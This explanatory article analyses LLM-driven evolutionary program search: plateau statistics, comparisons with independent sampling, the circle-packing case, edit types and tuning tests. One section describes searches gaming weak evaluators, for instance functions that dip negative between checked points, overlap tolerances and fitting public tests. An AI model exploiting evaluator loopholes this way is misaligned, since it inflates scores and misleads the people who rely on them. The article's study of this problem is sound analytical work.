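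In about 69% of runs driven by chance alone, a single plateau takes up more than half the budget. Godrèche and colleagues report that the longest plateau is the last one in 62.4% of long runs. A typical chance-driven run therefore ends in its longest plateau and looks like a search that can no longer find improvements.

*SPECEVO* (Ha, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) reports stagnation rates, which allow a direct comparison. A run's stagnation rate is its longest stretch without a new best, divided by its total number of evaluations. On mathematical problems, the paper reports a rate of 17.5% for SpecEvo, a search system that uses cheap language models to write most of the programs and an expensive one occasionally. It reports 22.4% for LEVI, a rival system that also mixes cheap and expensive models.

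Their definition includes the stretch after the last new best, as the block calculation does, but leaves out the new best that opens each block. Each stretch is therefore one evaluation shorter than its block, which leaves the expected stagnation rate for 500 independent draws at about 62%. The two systems' rates are roughly a third of that, so their new bests were spaced far more evenly than expected by chance.

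That is good evidence that the search improves on its own results, but little evidence of whether the progress was worthwhile. Any strict increase ends a stretch, so on a problem such as circle packing, a gain in the tenth decimal place is enough. The rate also depends on when the run ends. A search that reaches its limit at evaluation 200 has a rate of at least 20% if the run ends at 250, and at least 60% if it ends at 500.

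Fixed limits on waiting have a related problem, because chance alone can produce long waits. One of SpecEvo's two internal warning signs reaches its maximum after 100 evaluations without a new best. With independent draws, the 100 evaluations after evaluation 400 would bring no new best 80% of the time.

### How real runs differ from independent draws

Evolutionary search violates the assumption of a fixed distribution on purpose. When better programs become parents, later scores tend to be higher, which makes new bests more frequent and plateaus shorter. Wergen reviews a model in which the average score rises by a constant amount *c* at each draw. For one bell-like distribution, the Gumbel, the chance of a new best at draw *n* is

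(1 − e^(−*c*)) / (1 − e^(−*nc*))

If the average score rises steadily, the chance that the *n*th evaluation sets a new best settles at a constant as *n* grows, instead of falling towards zero. When the rise per evaluation is 4% of the scores' standard deviation, that constant is about 5%. A run of 512 evaluations would then have about 29 new bests, compared with 7 if the average did not rise.

A second difference is that a child usually resembles its parent, so successive scores are not independent. In the extreme case, a random walk, each score is the last one plus a random step, up or down with equal probability. Godrèche and colleagues show that the expected number of new bests then grows with the square root of the number of steps, which gives about 26 in 512 steps. But *Universal Record Statistics of Random Walks and Lévy Flights* (2008) puts the longest plateau at 62.7% of the run,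 almost the same as the 62.4% for independent draws. A steady upward trend can therefore explain SpecEvo's low stagnation rate, but resemblance between parent and child alone cannot.

Other features of real runs make new bests rarer. A problem may have a best possible score, and a search that reaches it can't improve further. The model may keep proposing programs it has already written, so that a hundred evaluations contain only a few different attempts. The archive may fill with relatives of one mediocre program. In a single run, the upward trend can be stronger at first and these effects stronger later.

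If the evaluator is noisy, new bests can appear without any improvement. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested searches for programs that arrange several calls to a language model to answer competition mathematics questions. The searches scored each program on 30 questions, each asked three times. For one program, they estimate that reducing the standard deviation of its measured accuracy to half a percentage point would take more than 60 repeats, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.2 points with three repeats. Among 50 equally good programs, the luckiest would then score about 5 points above its true accuracy, and the search would report it as the best. The programs that the searches chose lost more than 10 points on the next year's questions, while a simple majority vote over several answers lost about 5.

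### How the score shapes the steps

Whole-number scores allow ties, which make new bests rarer. Wergen, Volovik and colleagues (2012) calculated the size of this effect in *Rounding Effects in Record Statistics*. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, rounding them down to the nearest hundredth lowers the chance of a new best at the 100th evaluation from 1% to about 0.6%. At the 500th, it lowers the chance from 0.2% to about 0.007%, because by then some earlier program has almost certainly scored 0.99, the highest possible rounded score.

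The effect is strongest when the score has an upper limit, as in the cap set problem, where scores are also whole numbers. Rounding hardly matters in the long run if the distribution has a heavy upper tail, meaning that extremely high scores are not very rare. Ties are common in practice. Wergen and colleagues examined 50 years of temperatures from 361 American weather stations, given in whole degrees Fahrenheit, and found that only 75% of the highs that equalled or beat the previous record beat it.

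A pass mark has a stronger effect than rounding. Suppose a program needs two changes, and each has a 1 in 20 chance of appearing in any attempt. If the evaluator rewards each change separately, the search needs at most about 40 attempts on average, and the curve has two small steps. If the program scores nothing until it has both changes, and the search keeps no half-finished versions, both must appear in the same attempt. That takes about 400 attempts on average and produces one large step, even though each change is as likely as before.

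When draws are independent, the shape of the score distribution determines how large the gains are but doesn't affect when new bests occur. If scores are spread evenly below a fixed limit, each new best closes half of the remaining gap on average, so the gains shrink. With an exponential tail, where the chance of exceeding a score falls by the same factor for each extra point, the average gain stays the same throughout the run. With a heavy tail, the gains grow. For example, if the chance of scoring above *x* is proportional to 1/*x*, half of all new bests at least double the previous best.

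This gives a benchmark for how much of a run's total gain comes from its largest step. Even when the tail is exponential, and so not heavy, the largest of six successive gains makes up about 41% of their total on average, compared with 17% if all six were equal. A run in which one step brings 40% of the improvement is therefore unremarkable. A large step late in a run is more surprising when the score has a natural limit, because chance alone would then produce small late steps.

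### Smooth averages and stalled runs

Averaging over runs can hide jumps, and it also smooths out the steps that chance alone produces. If each run draws repeatedly from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, its best value rises in steps, but the average best value after *N* draws is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*, which rises smoothly with *N*.

Xing, He and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, provide data on both averages and single runs. They tested five small open models, four from the Qwen3 family and one Llama model, on three geometry problems: packing 26 circles into a square, placing 16 points so that the closest pair is as far apart as possible relative to the farthest pair, and placing 11 points in a triangle so that no three of them form a very small triangle. Each search was greedy, always using the best program so far as the parent. A budget of *C*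 calls to the model was divided into *T* generations of *N* programs each, so that

*C* = *T* × *N*

The team tried budgets of up to 512 calls (128 for the two smallest models) and many ways of dividing them, with ten runs for each combination. They scaled the scores so that 1 matched the best published result. For each budget, they plotted the average score under the best division against the computation used. The curve rose smoothly for every model.

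Single runs looked quite different from the smooth average. With 512 generations of one program each, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model did well in most circle-packing runs, but several of its runs on the other two problems stalled at low scores. The smooth average isn't evidence against jumps, since independent draws would also produce a smooth average.

The stalled runs are also weaker evidence than they seem. One run on the point-spacing problem found its last new best at generation 8 of 512. With independent draws, the chance of the last improvement coming that early is 8/512, or 1.6%. But the team made 30 such runs with this model, ten per problem, and the chance that at least one of them would stop improving so early is about 38%. Evidence that the run was truly stuck would have to come from the programs it generated.

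### Does evolution beat independent sampling?

Independent sampling is also a search method in its own right, and it is easy to run. Gideoni and colleagues compared it with ShinkaEvolve on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, giving each method a budget of $20 per problem. All the methods used Gemini 2.5 models and prompts with little expert advice. The team also tested sequential conditioned sampling, which shows the model three programs chosen at random from those in the previous generation that ran without errors. Neither baseline favors higher-scoring parents.

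Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. On ten contest-style programming problems, with 50 programs per method, each baseline beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. This is consistent with EvoTrace's contest runs, where luck would also explain when each run reached its best result.

ShinkaEvolve beat both baselines on three of the nine mathematical problems. Its clearest win was on the constant that measures how flat a function can be when combined with itself, where a higher bound is better. It reached 0.8955, against 0.8739 for independent sampling and 0.8795 for sequential sampling. Its margin over the better baseline on circle packing was tiny, 2.63598 against 2.63590. On the kissing number in 11 dimensions, the baselines placed 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve placed 402. AlphaEvolve had reached 593, probably with a much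 larger budget and more expert knowledge, so a $20 budget may be too small to show what evolution can do on that problem.

ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, which matters because its results vary. On circle packing, it found its best known result in three of three runs with its usual expert prompt, but in only one of three with the plainer prompt. If only one method in a comparison gets the expert prompt, readers could easily mistake an advantage that came from the prompt for one that came from the search. But both baselines did worse with ShinkaEvolve's prompt than without it.

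How a person sets up the problem can matter more than any of these methods. One problem is to find how tightly a function and its frequency spectrum can both be confined, and a lower bound is better. ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues allowed a wider class of functions and made the calculation more stable, all three reached 0.3482. Searching had earlier improved the bound only from 0.3523 to 0.3521.

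Evolution has a clearer advantage when a good program is hard to write in one go. Independent sampling matched or beat AIDE, a search system built for machine-learning competitions, on only two of ten competitions. Sequential sampling did so on six. Seeing earlier programs seems to have helped the model, even without any preference for the best ones.

Xing and colleagues tested the value of repeated improvement more directly. With a single generation, their search is independent sampling, since every program is an edit of the same starting program. They compared this with the best way of dividing the same budget into generations. Picking the best of many divisions favours evolution even if the number of generations makes no difference, so they shuffled the scores among the divisions 20,000 times. The *p*-value is the share of shuffles that gave an equally large advantage. Of the 12 combinations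 of model and problem, four had *p* below 0.05. The table shows all four, with two of the circle-packing results for comparison.

| Problem | Model | Independent sampling | Best division | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | Qwen3-8B | 0.339 | 0.672 | 0.002 |
| Triangle | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.047 | 0.253 | 0.013 |
| Point spacing | Qwen3-4B | 0.694 | 0.906 | 0.002 |
| Point spacing | Qwen3-14B | 0.867 | 0.981 | below 0.001 |
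| Circle packing | Qwen3-8B | 0.989 | 0.999 | 0.13 |
| Circle packing | Qwen3-14B | 0.926 | 0.980 | 0.07 |

Chance alone would produce, on average, fewer than one p-value below 0.05 in 12 tests, so repeated improvement does help on some problems. The triangle problem left the most room for repeated improvement to help. Its starting program scores zero, and 512 independent edits by the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model reached only about a third of the best published score. On circle packing, the same model came within about 1% of the published record without building on any of its own programs.

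## What changes in the program when the score jumps?

A score can rise for four reasons. The new program may solve the task by a different method, which takes a structural edit. It may keep the method and use better numerical constants, which takes only a parametric edit. It may call a tool, such as a numerical library, that solves the hard part of the task. Or it may fit some peculiarity of the evaluator, in which case the gain disappears on other tests. The progress curve looks the same in all four cases, and a single edit can combine several of them.

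It takes extra experiments to tell whether a jump came from a new method, better constants, a borrowed tool or a quirk of the evaluator. Tuning the old program's constants too helps separate the first two. If the old program scores 2.0, the new one scores 2.5, and tuning brings the old one to 2.4, then better constants alone could have supplied at least 0.4 of the gain, and at most 0.1 needed the new method. Giving a borrowed tool to the starting program, without running the search, shows what the tool contributes. Scoring the program on tests that the search never used, or checking its output exactly, can reveal a gain that depends on the evaluator.

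### From placed circles to an optimizer

Many papers in this field use the same test problem, which is to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The circles can differ in size but can't overlap or cross the edge of the square. A simple baseline is a 5 × 5 grid of circles with radius 0.1, plus one circle with a radius of about 0.041 in a gap between four of them, which gives a sum of about 2.541.

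Hugging Face's *OpenEvolve* (2025), the article that introduced the OpenEvolve system, prints code from four stages of its work on this problem.

| Stage | How the program places the circles | Sum of radii |
|---|---|---|
| Start | one circle in the centre, rings of 8 and 16 around it | 1.87 |
| Generation 10 | a centre circle with a hexagonal ring of 6 around it, and the rest outside | 2.18 |
| Generation 100 | staggered rows of five and six | 2.32 |
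| Final | a numerical optimizer adjusts every position and radius | 2.634 |

The first three programs are little more than lists of coordinates. At generation 10, the centre circle has a radius of 0.1675, and the six circles around it have a radius of 0.1035, with a gap of 0.0005 between them and the centre circle. By generation 100 the rings are gone, and the first row has five circles centred at a height of 0.166 and at horizontal positions of 0.166, 0.333, 0.500, 0.667 and 0.834. These steps change both the pattern and the constants. After 100 generations the score was still well below that of the 5 × 5 grid, which is simple enough to draw by hand.

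The final program doesn't choose a pattern. It states what a good packing is and leaves the rest to SciPy, a free Python library for scientific computing. There are 78 unknowns: two coordinates and a radius for each circle. The program asks for the largest possible sum of radii, subject to 325 conditions, one for each pair of circles, of the form

distance between centres − (*r_i* + *r_j*) ≥ 0

and further conditions that keep the circles inside the square. SciPy's SLSQP routine (sequential least squares programming) then improves a starting layout step by step. At each step it replaces the problem with a simpler one that is accurate near the current layout, solves that, and moves towards the answer. It stops when no small move helps, so the result depends on the starting layout.

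This is a new method for the program and a borrowed tool at the same time. In size, though, the step is less exceptional than it sounds. It added about 0.314, and the first ten generations had added about 0.31. (The article gives only these four scores, so each step may contain several new bests.)

The developer also intervened before the jump. The Hugging Face article describes a second phase, meant to break the plateau, with a larger population, a fifth island, less emphasis on the best programs, and rewritten instructions that suggested optimization techniques to the model. Because these four changes were made together, it isn't possible to tell which of them ended the plateau, but the new instructions suggested the kind of method that ended it. *OpenEvolve*, Sharma's slides about the system, lists the choice to allow or forbid existing libraries among the things to watch out for.

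### ShinkaEvolve's 150 programs

ShinkaEvolve needed only 150 programs to reach a circle-packing score of 2.63598, against 2.63586 for AlphaEvolve and 2.634 for the best packing before that. According to Lange and colleagues, the program it evolved first arranges circles along a spiral, turning by the golden angle (about 137.5 degrees) from one to the next, and puts some at the corners and edges. The optimizer SLSQP then refines the layout. The program runs this refinement within simulated annealing, which makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse layout to escape a dead end. The changes alternate between moving single circles and rotating whole rings. Worse layouts are accepted less often as a "temperature" falls, and the program raises the temperature again from time to time.

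ShinkaEvolve's run had a rapid early phase, in which programs began to optimize the radii, and then a long phase of small gains, in which optimization under explicit constraints appeared. The same kind of tool gave OpenEvolve a jump, but ShinkaEvolve's earlier programs were already optimizing part of the packing, so there was less left to gain. How far a score jumps when the method changes depends on how poor the previous programs were.

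Optimizing the radii alone is worth a lot, because it is an easy problem with an exact answer. *ExpEvolve* (2026) uses a version of the task in which the evolved program proposes only the centres. Once these are fixed, the conditions are

*r_i* + *r_j* ≤ distance between centres *i* and *j*

*r_i* ≤ distance from centre *i* to the nearest side

Every condition is linear in the radii, so a standard linear-programming solver finds the best radii for that layout. A program that guesses the radii usually scores lower than its layout allows.

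Some of these ideas were in ShinkaEvolve's prompt, which Gideoni and colleagues reprint. The prompt suggests placing circles at corners and edges, varying their sizes, and using SciPy's linear programming or SLSQP to find the radii for given centres. It doesn't mention a spiral, simulated annealing or rotating rings. The hints made success more likely, but ShinkaEvolve also reached this score once without them. Even independent sampling, with no hints and no search, reached 2.632.

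Other searches arrived at much the same method. The example program in *EvoAlloc* (2026) tries several starting layouts, anneals each one for up to 35,000 steps, refines it by following gradients, and finishes with a linear program for the radii. A hobby project by alfredclwong (2025), whose prompt listed SciPy as available and gave 2.635 as the score to beat, reached 2.635983 with a much simpler search. That score matches ShinkaEvolve's in every digit given, so the two programs probably found the same packing.

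### How much of this was discovery?

An optimizer can also work on the problem without any evolved code. In *Global Optimization for Combinatorial Geometry Problems Revisited in the Era of LLMs*, Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026) wrote down the conditions on the circles directly and gave them to two general-purpose solvers, the open-source SCIP and the commercial FICO Xpress. The unmodified solvers matched almost all of the best known packings of circles in a square. For 32 circles they reached 2.93957, ahead of AlphaEvolve's 2.93794. The paper gives no separate figure for 26 circles in a square, and the collection used for comparison lists most records to only three decimal places, so most matches can be checked only to that precision.

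In their longer study, *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, Berthold, Kamp and colleagues typically allowed the direct approach 5,000 seconds of local optimization from random starting layouts, then 10,000 seconds of global search. Even so, it doesn't settle which packing is best. The circles' total area can't exceed 1, so the sum of the radii of *n* circles can't exceed √(*n*/π). For 26 circles that limit is about 2.877, some 9% above the sum for the best known packing.

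The search that produced the single script that broke ten circle-packing records comes close to testing what happens when the starting program is given the tool. Its starting program was a solver that adjusts many random layouts and finds the radii by linear programming. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* reports that this solver beat all ten records before the language model had proposed anything. The model's changes then raised the total over 12 packing problems from 59.39 to 59.98. The starting program accounted for roughly three-quarters of the improvement over the old records.

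The old records were also weak. The record for 102 circles was 5.055, lower than the 5.164 for 101 circles, even though adding one tiny circle to the 101-circle packing would have given nearly 5.164. On 26 circles, which many people had already tried, the script didn't beat the record.

For 26 circles, the search produced a better packing than anyone had published, using methods that were already standard. The main step, using a numerical optimizer, came from a library and in some cases from the prompt. The search added a good combination of starting layouts and random moves, which improved on OpenEvolve's final score by about 0.002. This fits what Georgiev and colleagues concluded from their 67 problems, that AlphaEvolve is best at results already within reach of current mathematics, where the obstacle is the time it takes to find the right combination of standard ideas. They doubt it is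 the right tool where progress needs a deep new insight.

### Nine kinds of edit

A single packing problem can't show which edits usually raise a score. Pelleriti and colleagues sorted the edits in EvoTrace, their collection of 121 recorded runs, into nine types. They developed the list by reading samples of edits, then had a language model label the rest.

| Edit type | What it does | Example from the runs |
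|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | changes numerical constants only | a new cooling rate for annealing |
| Local refinement | changes a detail inside an existing routine | a boundary bonus in a scoring rule |
| Architectural change | replaces a core part with a different approach | a formula instead of a scan over many graph sizes |
| Composition | adds a component beside the existing ones | an extra swap move in a search |
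| Efficiency | gets the same result at lower cost | a partial sort instead of a full one |
| Bug fix | corrects a defect | a check for a helper function that fails |
| Pruning | removes a part | deletion of a final optimization phase |
| Refactor | rearranges code without changing what it does | a definition moved further up |
| External dependency | adds or removes a library | optimization with the libraries JAX and Optax |

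Tuning, the parametric edit, was the most common label, but the types of edit most likely to raise the score were rarer. Pelleriti and colleagues measure the link between a label and a higher score with an odds ratio, which divides the odds of a higher score for edits with the label by the odds for edits without it. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If 20% of edits without a label raised the score, an odds ratio of 3.58 would mean that about 47% of edits with it did.

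| Edit type | Odds ratio for a higher score | Edits with this label | Approximate share of all 10,479 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| External dependency | 3.58 | 104 | 1% |
| Efficiency | 1.61 | 464 | 4% |
| Architectural change | 1.55 | 1,075 | 10% |

The evidence that the search should import more libraries and change constants less is fairly thin. The largest ratio is based on only 104 edits, and external dependency was the only label that failed the team's check of the labelling model. For this check, one researcher labelled 200 edits from three runs without seeing the model's answers, and the two sets of labels were identical for 74.5% of the edits. About two-thirds of all edits also have more than one label, so a library is often added together with a new method, and the ratio can't separate their effects.

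A bigger problem is that gains are measured against the parent, which may be a broken program. In the paper's main example of a helpful library, JAX and Optax brought a gain of 0.991, but the parent was a three-line file with a placeholder comment instead of a program. The efficiency example gained about 9.2 × 10^18 points, almost exactly 2^63, the limit of a common type of integer, so the parent probably had a placeholder score for a failed run. In the refactoring example, moving a definition gained 9,248 points, most likely because the parent hadn't compiled. Repairs like these are useful, but they don't show what ends a plateau.

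New bests are more informative, and they show a different pattern. Compared with their share of all edits, efficiency edits were 1.49 times as common among new bests, external dependencies 1.34 times and tuning 1.32 times. Since tuning was already the most common label, it must have occurred in more new bests than any other type. A structural edit may well have been the better choice for a single attempt, but most attempts adjusted constants, and these often succeeded. These figures don't account for the size of the gain, so they can't show which type of edit produced the jumps.

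The mix of edits also depends on whether the model is asked for edits or whole programs. On one contest problem, when DeepSeek's reasoning model wrote edits, about 20% of the code lines it changed were earlier lines brought back with different numbers. When it wrote whole programs, the share was 2%. If a team sees mostly parametric edits, its own settings may be the cause.

### Replaying the new bests

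To test whether a new best came from a good prompt or a lucky draw, Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 new bests and sent each saved prompt ten times. Repeats should often give a similar result if the prompt was good, but mostly fall short if the new best was a lucky draw.

Nearly all of the resulting programs ran and passed the evaluator's checks. Almost none was identical to the original, as expected, because a model that samples its words at random will hardly ever write the same long program twice. The median replay scored 0.76 of the original score, and the team concluded that the gain is broadly reproducible with different programs.

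That conclusion doesn't follow, because 0.76 is a share of the score, not of the gain. Applied to OpenEvolve's final packing, it would give 0.76 × 2.634, or about 2.00, which is less than OpenEvolve had reached by generation 10. A replay at that level would have lost the whole jump and more. The measure needed here is

(replay score − parent's score) / (original score − parent's score)

which is 1 if the replay repeats the whole gain and 0 if it only equals the parent.

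The results vary from case to case. Replays of one new best in circle packing, at iteration 68, scored almost exactly the same as the original, so that gain was repeatable. In a case from another mathematical problem, the replays reached 0.96 of the original score, but the paper describes the pattern as a return to the parent, which suggests they lost the gain. In a second circle-packing case, half of the replays failed the evaluator's checks. Two of the four cases the paper lists by name are labeled "neutral" and "regress", so some of the 36 may not have been improvements in the first place.

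The replays do support the narrower claim that a prompt from a moment of success usually leads to a working program of some quality, and that several different programs can reach a similar score.

### How far tuning alone would go

The tuning test gives the best evidence on structural against parametric gains. Pelleriti and colleagues write a program as *s*(θ), where *s* is its structure and θ stands for its numerical constants. If *f* is the score, the most that tuning could achieve with a given structure is

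f_tuned(s) = max over θ of f(s(θ))

They then subtract this from the final best score of the run that the program came from:

tuning gap = f_final − f_tuned(s)

A gap of zero or less means that tuning an intermediate program would have done at least as well as the rest of the run.

The team could only estimate the maximum. A language model read each program once and proposed up to eight constants, with a range for each. Bayesian optimization then tried 24 settings of these constants. The first eight were random, and a statistical model chose the other 16 by predicting which settings were most promising from the results so far.

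Tuning improved 22 of 36 intermediate programs, left eight unchanged and lowered the scores of six. The paper compares 15 of the tuned programs with the final best score of their run, and 13 matched or beat it, with a median advantage of 0.025. The largest gain was on the problem of placing points so that no three form a very small triangle. The run had reached 0.521 after 100 iterations, and tuning one of its intermediate programs gave 0.886.

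The mathematical runs in EvoTrace kept finding new bests late in their budgets, and the test suggests that a procedure using much less compute could have made much of that late progress. That fits how the programs grew. In the median mathematical run, the final best program was 1.33 times as long as the starting program but had 1.70 times as many numerical constants, which gives a tuner many values to adjust.

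The test shows that tuning constants can reach the same score, but the late gains in the actual runs may have come from a better method. The structure still matters, because the intermediate program had to be written before its constants could be tuned, and no setting of the constants in OpenEvolve's ring pattern would turn it into an optimizer.

The test may also overstate the benefit of tuning for two reasons. The constants could include the number of iterations and restarts, which the tuner could raise to five or ten times the original value. Some tuned programs may have scored higher only because they searched for longer within the evaluator's time limit. If a program starts from random layouts, its score also varies between runs, so the best of 24 will tend to look better even if the constants make no difference. Running the unchanged program 24 times would have been a useful control.

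On the other hand, six programs did worse after tuning, so 24 trials were sometimes too few even to match the original score, and more trials might have led to higher scores. The result is a good reason to tune a program before concluding that a search has found a new method. But it rests on 15 comparisons, all on mathematical problems, and doesn't show how often tuning would matter on other kinds of task.

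### Gains that disappear on other tests

Some jumps reflect a weakness in the evaluator. Besides the irregular functions that exploited a numerical approximation, Georgiev and colleagues describe a more general "cheating phenomenon". One cause was checking a condition only at selected points when it should hold everywhere. For example, if a function must never be negative but the evaluator checks only a thousand points, a program can raise its score with a function that dips below zero between them. Unreliable answers from cheap language models used in the problem setup created another loophole. The search could also drift towards stable but trivial solutions that a badly designed evaluator rewarded.

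Circle packing has a mild version of the same problem. Numerical solvers usually treat a condition as satisfied if the error is below about 10^-6. If the evaluator allows circles to overlap by that much, every circle can grow slightly, and the sum of the 26 radii can rise by about 10^-5 without any improvement in the packing. ShinkaEvolve's lead of 0.00012 over AlphaEvolve is about ten times larger, so the tolerance wouldn't explain it, but it could explain a record that differs only in the sixth decimal place. Berthold and colleagues avoid the issue by adjusting the radii afterwards until the packing passes an exact check.

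An evaluator can also be sound but cover too few cases, as in the nine EvoTrace contest runs whose scores rose on the public tests and fell on the private ones. Six of these losses were under 100 rating points, including one of a single point, and the other three were 489, 1,610 and 1,995 points. The private gains were similarly uneven, with three above 1,600 points and the rest below 40.

Small losses may be mostly noise. Very large ones could come from a gradual fit to the public tests, or from the program crashing or running out of time on some of the private cases. The paper doesn't separate these causes.

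Of the four search systems, ShinkaEvolve improved the private result in four of six runs and EvoX in none of eight. Pelleriti and colleagues nevertheless found that the choice of problem predicted a loss better than the choice of system did. On one problem, AHC027, three of the four systems lost points in private, and only ShinkaEvolve gained.

Lange and colleagues report limited overfitting and an average gain of 2.3% on the same ten contest problems. On AHC039, their improved program would have moved from fifth to second place in the original contest, while EvoTrace's ShinkaEvolve run on that problem lost 32 points on the private score. The starting programs may explain some of the difference, because Lange and colleagues began with the best solutions that another AI agent had found.

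## Why do plateaus last?

Genetic algorithms evolve strings of 0s and 1s by copying the better ones and flipping bits at random. They too go long stretches without improving and then improve suddenly. Van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Mitchell gave an early explanation in *Finite Populations Induce Metastability in Evolutionary Search* (1996). They worked out how an infinitely large population would behave and then showed that plateaus appear because real populations are finite. An infinite population always contains a few copies of any better string, while a finite one has to wait until random bit flips produce one.

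A search can plateau even where there is no local optimum (a program that every small change makes worse). Van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Mitchell (1998) showed this in an analysis of test problems called Royal Road functions, so a plateau does not prove that the search has reached a dead end. They call such states metastable, meaning that they look stable but eventually end.

### Drift among equal scores

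The mechanism is easiest to see in the Royal Staircase, a close relative of these problems. *Optimizing Epochal Evolutionary Search* (van Nimwegen and Crutchfield, 1998) uses it to study how long such searches take. Each string consists of blocks of equal length. Its score is 1 plus the number of blocks containing only 1s, counting from the left and stopping at the first incomplete block.

With blocks of four bits, 1111 0010, 1111 0110 and 1111 0111 all score 2, and only 1111 1111 scores 3. The string 1111 0111 is one bit flip away from scoring 3, but it has the same score as the other two, so the algorithm copies all three equally often.

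During a plateau, random flips keep changing the unfinished block even though the best score stays the same. The population drifts through the set of equally good strings, called a neutral network, until a flip turns one of them into a string with a higher score. Copies of that string spread quickly, and the population starts drifting again at the new score.

*Metastable Evolutionary Dynamics* distinguishes two kinds of obstacle. At a fitness barrier, every route to a better string passes through worse ones. At an entropy barrier, there is a route through equally good strings, but it is hard to find because many other equally good strings don't lead to a better one. The Royal Staircase has only entropy barriers.

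Program searches can drift in this way only if they keep programs with tied scores. FunSearch does, because programs with equal scores share a cluster and any of them can become a parent. The greedy search that Xing and colleagues ran replaces its parent only when a child scores strictly higher, so during a plateau it continues from the same parent and doesn't drift.

Archives also remove one cause of delay, the loss of improvements after they are found. In van Nimwegen and Crutchfield's runs, the algorithm replaced its whole population every generation and often lost a better string several times before it spread through the population. A search that keeps its best program in an archive has to find each improvement only once.

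### The waiting time

Suppose that each proposal has a chance *p* of being an improvement, whatever happened to the earlier ones. The wait is longer than *n* proposals only if the first *n* all fail, so

P(wait > *n*) = (1 − *p*)^*n*

This is the geometric distribution. To get the mean wait *m*, look one proposal ahead. The search always uses that proposal, and with probability 1 − *p* it is then back where it started:

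*m* = 1 + (1 − *p*) × *m*, so *m* = 1/*p*

If *p* is 1/200, the mean wait is 200 proposals. The median is only about 138, because a few very long waits pull up the mean. One wait in twenty is longer than about 600.

The geometric distribution is memoryless. A search that has already failed 300 times still needs 200 more proposals on average, and its chance of escaping within the next 100 is 39%, the same as at the start.

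With independent draws, the chance *p* of beating the current best score stays fixed until a draw beats it. This is consistent with the result that the chance of a new best falls as a run gets longer, because that result applies to an observer who doesn't know *p*. Such an observer has to average over all the values *p* might have, and that average falls as evaluations accumulate, since the best of many scores is usually hard to beat.

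Geometrically distributed waiting times also explain why runs that differ only in their random numbers finish at very different times. With eight blocks of eight bits, van Nimwegen and Crutchfield's algorithm needed about 500,000 evaluations on average to complete the string, but some runs needed fewer than 100,000 and others well over a million.

A single geometric wait has a standard deviation about as large as its mean, so if a run consists of *k* equally hard waits, its total length has a standard deviation of about 1/√*k* of the mean. A companion paper, *Optimizing Epochal Evolutionary Search: Population-Size Dependent Theory*, covers four versions of the problem with four to ten blocks, for which this formula gives standard deviations of 32% to 50% of the mean. Over 500 runs of each version, the measured values were 40% to 55%. The agreement is reasonable, since the real waits aren't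 all equally hard, which would make the spread somewhat larger.

### How often the model proposes the right method

A language model can replace a program's entire method in one edit, whereas a bit flip changes only one position. Xing and colleagues found that a single round of edits to the same starting program gave scores spread widely between 0 and 1. A much better program may therefore be only one edit away, and how long the plateau lasts depends on how often the model writes that kind of program.

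Xing and colleagues suggest that each of their tasks has one high-scoring algorithmic family, and that the model's base rate of proposing it varies by task. They infer this from case studies of single runs with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, each with 512 generations of one program.

On circle packing, the good family calls an optimizer from SciPy. The prompt didn't suggest this. Run 10 first used one at generation 13, and its score rose from 0.558 to 0.840 in one step. By generation 24 it had reached 0.998.

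Run 6 spent its first 437 generations on hand-made patterns that placed circles of one fixed radius in rows. This method never scored above about 0.89 in any of the runs. Run 6's best score reached 0.67 at generation 88 and next improved 233 generations later. Two changes to the row spacing raised it to 0.82 by generation 327, and it stayed there for another 110 generations. The first SciPy program came at generation 438 and raised the score from 0.822 to 0.983.

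Luck could explain why run 6 took so much longer than run 10 to find a SciPy program. If every attempt in every run had the same 1-in-150 chance of producing one, there would be a 42% chance that at least one of ten runs took as long as run 6, and a 58% chance that at least one succeeded as early as run 10.

The good family is sometimes the less sophisticated one, as the point-spacing task shows. A program of about fifteen lines puts five points on an inner circle and eleven on an outer one, uses no optimizer, and scores 0.960. Three of the ten runs found it. Six others ended with optimizer-based programs that scored between 0.58 and 0.95, because the task has many local optima and the optimizers settled in poor ones. The SciPy programs that runs accepted scored 0.35 higher on average than the rest on circle packing, but 0.14 lower on point spacing.

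One of those six is the run that found no improvement after generation 8. It had accepted five optimizer programs in quick succession and then stayed at 0.675 for 504 generations. The fifth program used random numbers, so its score varied between executions, but the search compared every child with the program's score from a single execution. If that score was lucky, a slightly better child could easily lose.

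This problem has more than one strong family, though. The two-circle pattern is a higher plateau that a search can still improve on, since it can't score above 0.960 and the best published arrangement scores 1. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 0.981 with its best division of the budget, so at least some of its runs must have found another arrangement.

Run 5 of the triangle task got stuck in a different way. At generation 46, the search settled on a program that looked for points anywhere in the surrounding square and subtracted a penalty for each point outside the triangle. The penalty was the same however far outside a point lay, so it didn't show the optimizer which way to move the point to get it back inside. Of the next 466 children, 465 scored zero, and the other scored slightly less than its parent.

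The length of this plateau is weak evidence of a problem on its own, since a search with a 1 in 200 chance of improving on each edit would go that long without improving about 10% of the time. The 465 zeros are much stronger evidence, because nearly every edit broke the program and the search had hardly any working alternatives to compare.

### Repeated edits return to the same forms

The base rate can also be low because the model's edits keep returning to a few versions of a program. To test this, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, removed the score and had a model edit a program, then edit the result, and so on for 300 steps, accepting every valid program. The programs steered an agent around a grid, using a small language with instructions such as turning left or checking for a wall.

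They counted distinct programs and also distinct structures, which ignore details such as the direction of a turn. They ran Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with 50 wordings of the instruction on each of three starting programs, which produced 150 chains. In 87% of these, the model visited fewer than 20 structures in 300 steps, and the median was about ten. Most chains produced little that was new after 50 to 100 steps. Some ended up alternating between two programs.

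A classical genetic-programming operator, which replaces a random part of a program with a random new part, reached about 143 structures from the same starting programs, so the small language wasn't the cause.

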